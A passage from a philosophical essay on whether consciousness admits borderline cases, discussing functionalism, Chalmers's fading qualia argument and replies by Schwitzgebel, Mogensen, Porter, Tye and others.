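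The exact line might instead mark the appearance of a very small amount of consciousness. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, because having one penny is very much like having no money, but there is still an exact difference. He objects that no animal seems to be a good candidate for having so little consciousness. If a lizard has any visual experience, it presumably has about as much as its complex eyes and brain allow, rather than a single grey dot. The same applies to snails and ants. Attributing consciousness to something simple enough to have only a dot of experience would bring us close to panpsychism.

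These arguments give good reasons to doubt that anyone will find an exact line, but weaker reasons to think none exists. The noiseless latch, for example, has an exact boundary even though its voltages vary continuously. Schwitzgebel also assumes a broadly naturalistic theory of consciousness, and he acknowledges that someone sure that borderline cases are impossible could reject that assumption instead. Porter more or less does this.

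### Does it matter that we can't imagine it?

Schwitzgebel admits that borderline consciousness is hard to imagine. When we try to imagine a snail in such a state, we imagine either a very simple experience or a complete blank. But he thinks the attempt is contradictory, because we want to know what it is like to be in a state that isn't definitely like anything. If you looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only definitely bald people, you would never see a borderline case, but the crowd could still contain some.

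He similarly replies to Antony and Simon that their arguments may only show that our concept of consciousness is incomplete. In 1500, people could talk about gold and living things without knowing much about borderline cases. They might have thought that lead shades gradually into gold and that there is a sharp line between the living and the non-living, when the truth is closer to the reverse. Geoffrey Hall's *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2023) also criticises both arguments, but its objections mainly concern the logic of vagueness and how it relates to knowledge.

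Simon partly anticipates this reply. He accepts that there may be positive characterisations in words nobody has invented yet. He has in mind Russellian monism, which holds that physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter, and that consciousness depends on what matter is like in itself. If we had concepts of these inner natures, we might see why some cases are borderline. He considers the theory very speculative, but allows it could be an exception to his conclusion.

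The disagreement is over whether a borderline case has to be one that a competent speaker could recognise. This is plausible for "tall", because only our use of the word determines who counts as tall, but less plausible for words that name something in nature. Schwitzgebel observes that we can know that gold atoms have 79 protons without knowing what to say about protons held at unusual distances from one another. If "conscious" is more like "gold" than like "tall", Simon's first premise is doubtful.

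David Papineau instead locates the indeterminacy in the word "conscious". Suppose a community has a word for whale oil, and traders then introduce a petroleum product that looks and works the same. There may be no fact about whether the word applies to the new product, because nobody ever settled whether the word referred to a chemical type or to anything with that use. Papineau thinks it may likewise be unsettled whether "conscious" refers to a neural property or a functional one. According to Schwitzgebel, Chin's *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (2015) defends a similar view. But this doesn't obviously conflict with claim 1. Papineau himself says that how things are for a silicon copy of a person is not vague. Porter could agree that the word is unclear and still insist that the copy's experience, if it has one, is exact.

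Tomasik, a functionalist, denies claim 1 more directly. If consciousness is a category like life, asking whether person 417 really sees red is like asking whether a virus is really alive. We can know every fact about the virus and still not have an answer. This view is consistent, but it uncomfortably implies that whether a borderline creature is suffering depends partly on how we decide to use the word. Most people who worry about a creature's suffering don't think they are worrying about a word. Schwitzgebel's position is easier to accept because he thinks "conscious" refers to an obvious property that our experiences share, and that only the edges of this property are vague.

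### Fading qualia

Accepting borderline consciousness also has a cost for functionalists, because it weakens a well-known argument for their view. Chalmers's fading qualia argument, which is related to the dancing qualia argument, aims to show that a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious. Dave is watching a loud and colourful basketball game. Robot has the same functional organisation as Dave, but silicon chips take the place of his neurons. Suppose that Robot has no experiences, and imagine a series of people between Dave and Robot, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip. Chalmers considers two possibilities:

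- At some point in the series, vivid experience disappears completely because of a single neuron. Chalmers rejects this because the point would be entirely arbitrary and unlike anything else in the laws of nature.
- Experience gradually fades. Joe, halfway along, then sees pale pink where Dave sees bright red, but says and believes that he sees bright red, because he functions exactly as Dave does. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience.

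He concludes that Robot is conscious after all.

In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) proposes a third possibility, that it is indeterminate whether Joe has exactly the same vivid experience as Dave, but determinate that he has no other experience. Joe therefore never has a faded experience that he fails to notice. This fits a biological theory on which Dave's experience is a certain pattern of *brain* activity. The pattern stays the same throughout the series, but it becomes less and less clear that what has the pattern is a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

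Some theories of vagueness use degrees of truth to make this more precise. Suppose the acceptable definitions of "brain" differ in the minimum share of working parts that must be neurons, from 30% to 70%. If 60% of Joe's parts are neurons, he has a brain according to three quarters of these definitions, so "Joe has Dave's experience" is three-quarters true. At 40%, it is one-quarter true. The sentence becomes less true at each step across this range, but it is not true of any particular pair of neighbours that one has the experience and the next does not.

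The reply also depends on holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. Suppose we replace all the neurons that encode visual information first. If the remaining neurons could produce experience by themselves, Joe would hear the game without seeing it, yet insist that he saw it. To avoid this result, Mogensen has to say that the remaining neurons contribute to experience only as part of the whole pattern. He considers both holism and borderline consciousness plausible, but acknowledges that both are controversial.

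Mogensen offers epistemicists, who think that the word "brain" has an exact boundary, a defence of the view that experience could disappear suddenly. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly on the pencil each time, the writing gets fainter until there is no sentence left, but the socks it describes never get paler. Similarly, whatever carries Dave's experience could degrade while the experience remained one of bright colours, until the carrier was gone.

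Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez also defend sudden disappearance, using an equation for the vividness of experience, H:

dH/dt = LH + H<sup>3</sup> − H<sup>5</sup>,

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. If L is slightly above −0.25, vividness can remain steady at a little over 0.7. If L is slightly below −0.25, no positive level is steady and H falls towards 0. So replacing a single neuron could eventually extinguish a vivid experience. Mogensen objects that there is no reason to believe that vividness follows this equation, and that H still falls continuously. In fact, H gets closer and closer to 0 without ever reaching it, so on this model the experience would never quite end.

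Functionalists therefore can't accept borderline consciousness only when it suits them. If they can use it to answer Porter, someone who thinks consciousness requires living neurons can use it too. And if they reject the sudden disappearance of consciousness because any cut-off would be arbitrary, they are making the same objection Porter makes to their view.

### If experience varies continuously

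The idea that a conscious state can be borderline present doesn't help when a brain is on the boundary between two shades of red, because the person is definitely seeing a colour. It seems more natural to say that they see a shade in between than to say, as a functionalist could, that there is no fact about which colour they see. Porter's comparison with the electron is most convincing here.

Porter concedes that no sharp line is necessary if physical states and experiences both vary continuously and there is an exact mapping from one to the other. Suppose that the vividness of the flash of red is *n*/1,000, where *n* is the number of molecules taking part. (Strictly, *n* increases in steps, but they are very small.) Person 234 then sees a flash with a vividness of 0.234 and person 569 sees one with a vividness of 0.569, so there is no need to decide which person is the first to see red.

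However, we now have to choose a curve instead of a boundary. If vividness is (*n*/1,000)<sup>2</sup>, it is still 0 with no molecules and 1 with a thousand, but person 234 has a vividness of only 0.055 and person 569 has 0.324. Infinitely many other curves have the same end points. Both formulas also imply that a single molecule produces an extremely faint flash. If we think that people with fewer than 200 molecules see nothing, the curve has to stay at zero until 200 and then rise, which brings back an exact boundary. Schwitzgebel's objection to the Luminous Penny View applies here too.

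The continuous mapping still has an advantage for functionalists. Classifying states by their exact voltages puts almost no two brains in the same state. This matters much less if experience varies continuously with the voltages, because your pain and mine could then be very similar without being identical. Functionalists who accept this mapping don't need the output criterion to group microstates, but they still have to say which physical quantities count and how to compare them across systems. It is fairly clear how to compare the voltages in two human brains, but much less clear how to compare those voltages with the water pressures in a hydraulic brain.

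In a forum discussion, Porter asked a critic to explain what it means to barely have qualia, and how this would make an exact correspondence with microphysics less arbitrary. The critic replied with a model from graph theory. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and it is connected if you can get from any point to any other along the lines. Every graph is either connected or not, but some connected graphs are easier to disconnect than others. With five points, it takes the removal of one line to disconnect a chain, two to disconnect a ring, and four to disconnect a graph in which every point is joined to every other. A graph can therefore be only just connected without being a borderline case. The critic proposed that having qualia is an objective structural property of this kind, and asked where any arbitrariness could enter.

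The example shows that a property can be exact, well-founded and a matter of degree. But a brain isn't a graph until someone specifies the points and lines. We could use cells as points, but then we would need an exact definition of a cell. We could draw a line wherever one cell influences another, but every cell slightly influences every other, if only through gravity, so the graph would always be fully connected. If we require a minimum strength of influence, we have to choose the minimum.

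If physics supplied exact points and lines, a functionalist could define mental states exactly without the output criterion. Porter allows for such a theory, but an ordinary description of neurons and their signals doesn't provide exact points and lines.

### Are conscious states intrinsic?

Porter further objects that classifying a conscious state by its effects would be the wrong kind of classification even if outputs were perfectly exact, because he believes that such a state belongs to its owner intrinsically. Whether this is right depends on what "intrinsically" means.

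The claim that a conscious state needs an exact boundary could mean that the state must not depend on anyone's interpretation. Functional states can meet this condition, because one neuron affects the next however anyone interprets it.

"Intrinsic" could also mean that the state doesn't depend on anything outside its owner. Many dispositions meet this condition too. A wine glass would still be fragile if it were the only thing in the universe. Pelczar designed his perimetric properties to be intrinsic in this sense. Some versions of the output criterion don't meet this condition, such as the one that removed noise by including the surroundings in the microstate. This is a good reason to reject that version, but not to reject every classification by effects.

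Finally, the claim that a conscious state has an exact boundary could mean that the state has a nature beyond anything it does or would do. Porter clearly believes this, since he says that a computational description covers only a state's causal role and leaves out what the state is in itself. If he is right, no classification by effects could be complete. But his view is a denial of functionalism, so a functionalist has no reason to accept it as a premise. It also makes the charge of inexactness unnecessary, because functional states would be the wrong kind of thing to be conscious states even if they had exact boundaries.

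Being intrinsic, even in this strong sense, doesn't imply having an exact boundary. Russellian monists believe that consciousness depends on the inner nature of matter, and Simon allows that their theory might give consciousness borderline cases.

### Does the charge prove too much?

Neurons have blurred boundaries under any description, so the charge of inexactness may apply to much more than functionalism. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Antony (2006) argues that if our concept of a conscious state is exact, and correctly so, then common versions of several familiar theories are false. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, as an identity theorist might say, a pulse that dies away halfway along a fibre is a borderline case of pain. Many dualists believe that laws of nature link non-physical experiences to types of brain process. If experiences are exact, those laws would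 have to link them to inexact processes.

Porter isn't troubled by this, because he rejects every theory that identifies consciousness with physical properties that aren't exact at the smallest scale. Still, someone who abandons functionalism for a theory based on living neurons doesn't get a more exact criterion. Mogensen adds that assuming exactness when arguing against biological theories comes close to begging the question, since what counts as brain activity is obviously vague. If claim 1 conflicts with almost every mainstream theory, we have to ask whether we are more confident in claim 1 than in all of them together. Our confidence in claim 1 comes mainly from experiences that we definitely have, which provide little evidence about the boundary.

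Some dualists can't avoid the problem by denying claim 1. Michael Ryan Perkins argues in a dissertation on vagueness and the mind that strong versions of dualism can't accommodate borderline consciousness. Goff (2014) similarly argues, in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, that dualists who think only language is vague, not the world, have to hold that it is never vague whether something is conscious. If they also find it incredible that consciousness begins at some exact point in a gradual series, they may end up accepting that everything is conscious, as Goff does.

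Michael Tye used to believe that consciousness has borderline cases, as Schwitzgebel recounts in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), Tye argues that consciousness must be vague if it is physical, but that we can't conceive of borderline cases. He tries to solve this problem by separating two properties. In his view, all matter, including quarks, has an exact property that he calls consciousness*. An animal is conscious when matter with this property is arranged in the right way, roughly so that information becomes available across its brain. Whether an arrangement is right can be vague.

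Schwitzgebel objects that this adds a new fundamental property to nature just to satisfy a demand we shouldn't have made. The solution also gives Porter little of what he wants, because only consciousness* is exact, and even a stone has it. There would still be animals for which there is no fact about whether they are conscious.

Porter suggests that a quantum-entangled system might be a natural unit with an exact state of its own, because when particles are entangled, the state of the whole is more than the separate states of its parts. He proposes looking for entanglement among electrons, photons or vibrations in the water inside cells, or in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. These systems would interact with the ordinary signals that neuroscientists study.

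Porter acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence for the proposal. The best-known candidate for a subtle quantum effect in biology is in chlorophyll, and scientists disagree about its nature and role. He thinks the biggest challenge is to get entanglement on a scale larger than a single cell. He also accepts that finding entanglement in some stage of thinking wouldn't by itself solve the problem of vagueness. Entanglement comes in degrees, and particles in a warm brain constantly become entangled with their surroundings, so it isn't obvious where an entangled system ends. The proposal would also need an exact quantity, such as the topological quantum numbers he has mentioned, and nobody has found one that changes with what a person experiences.
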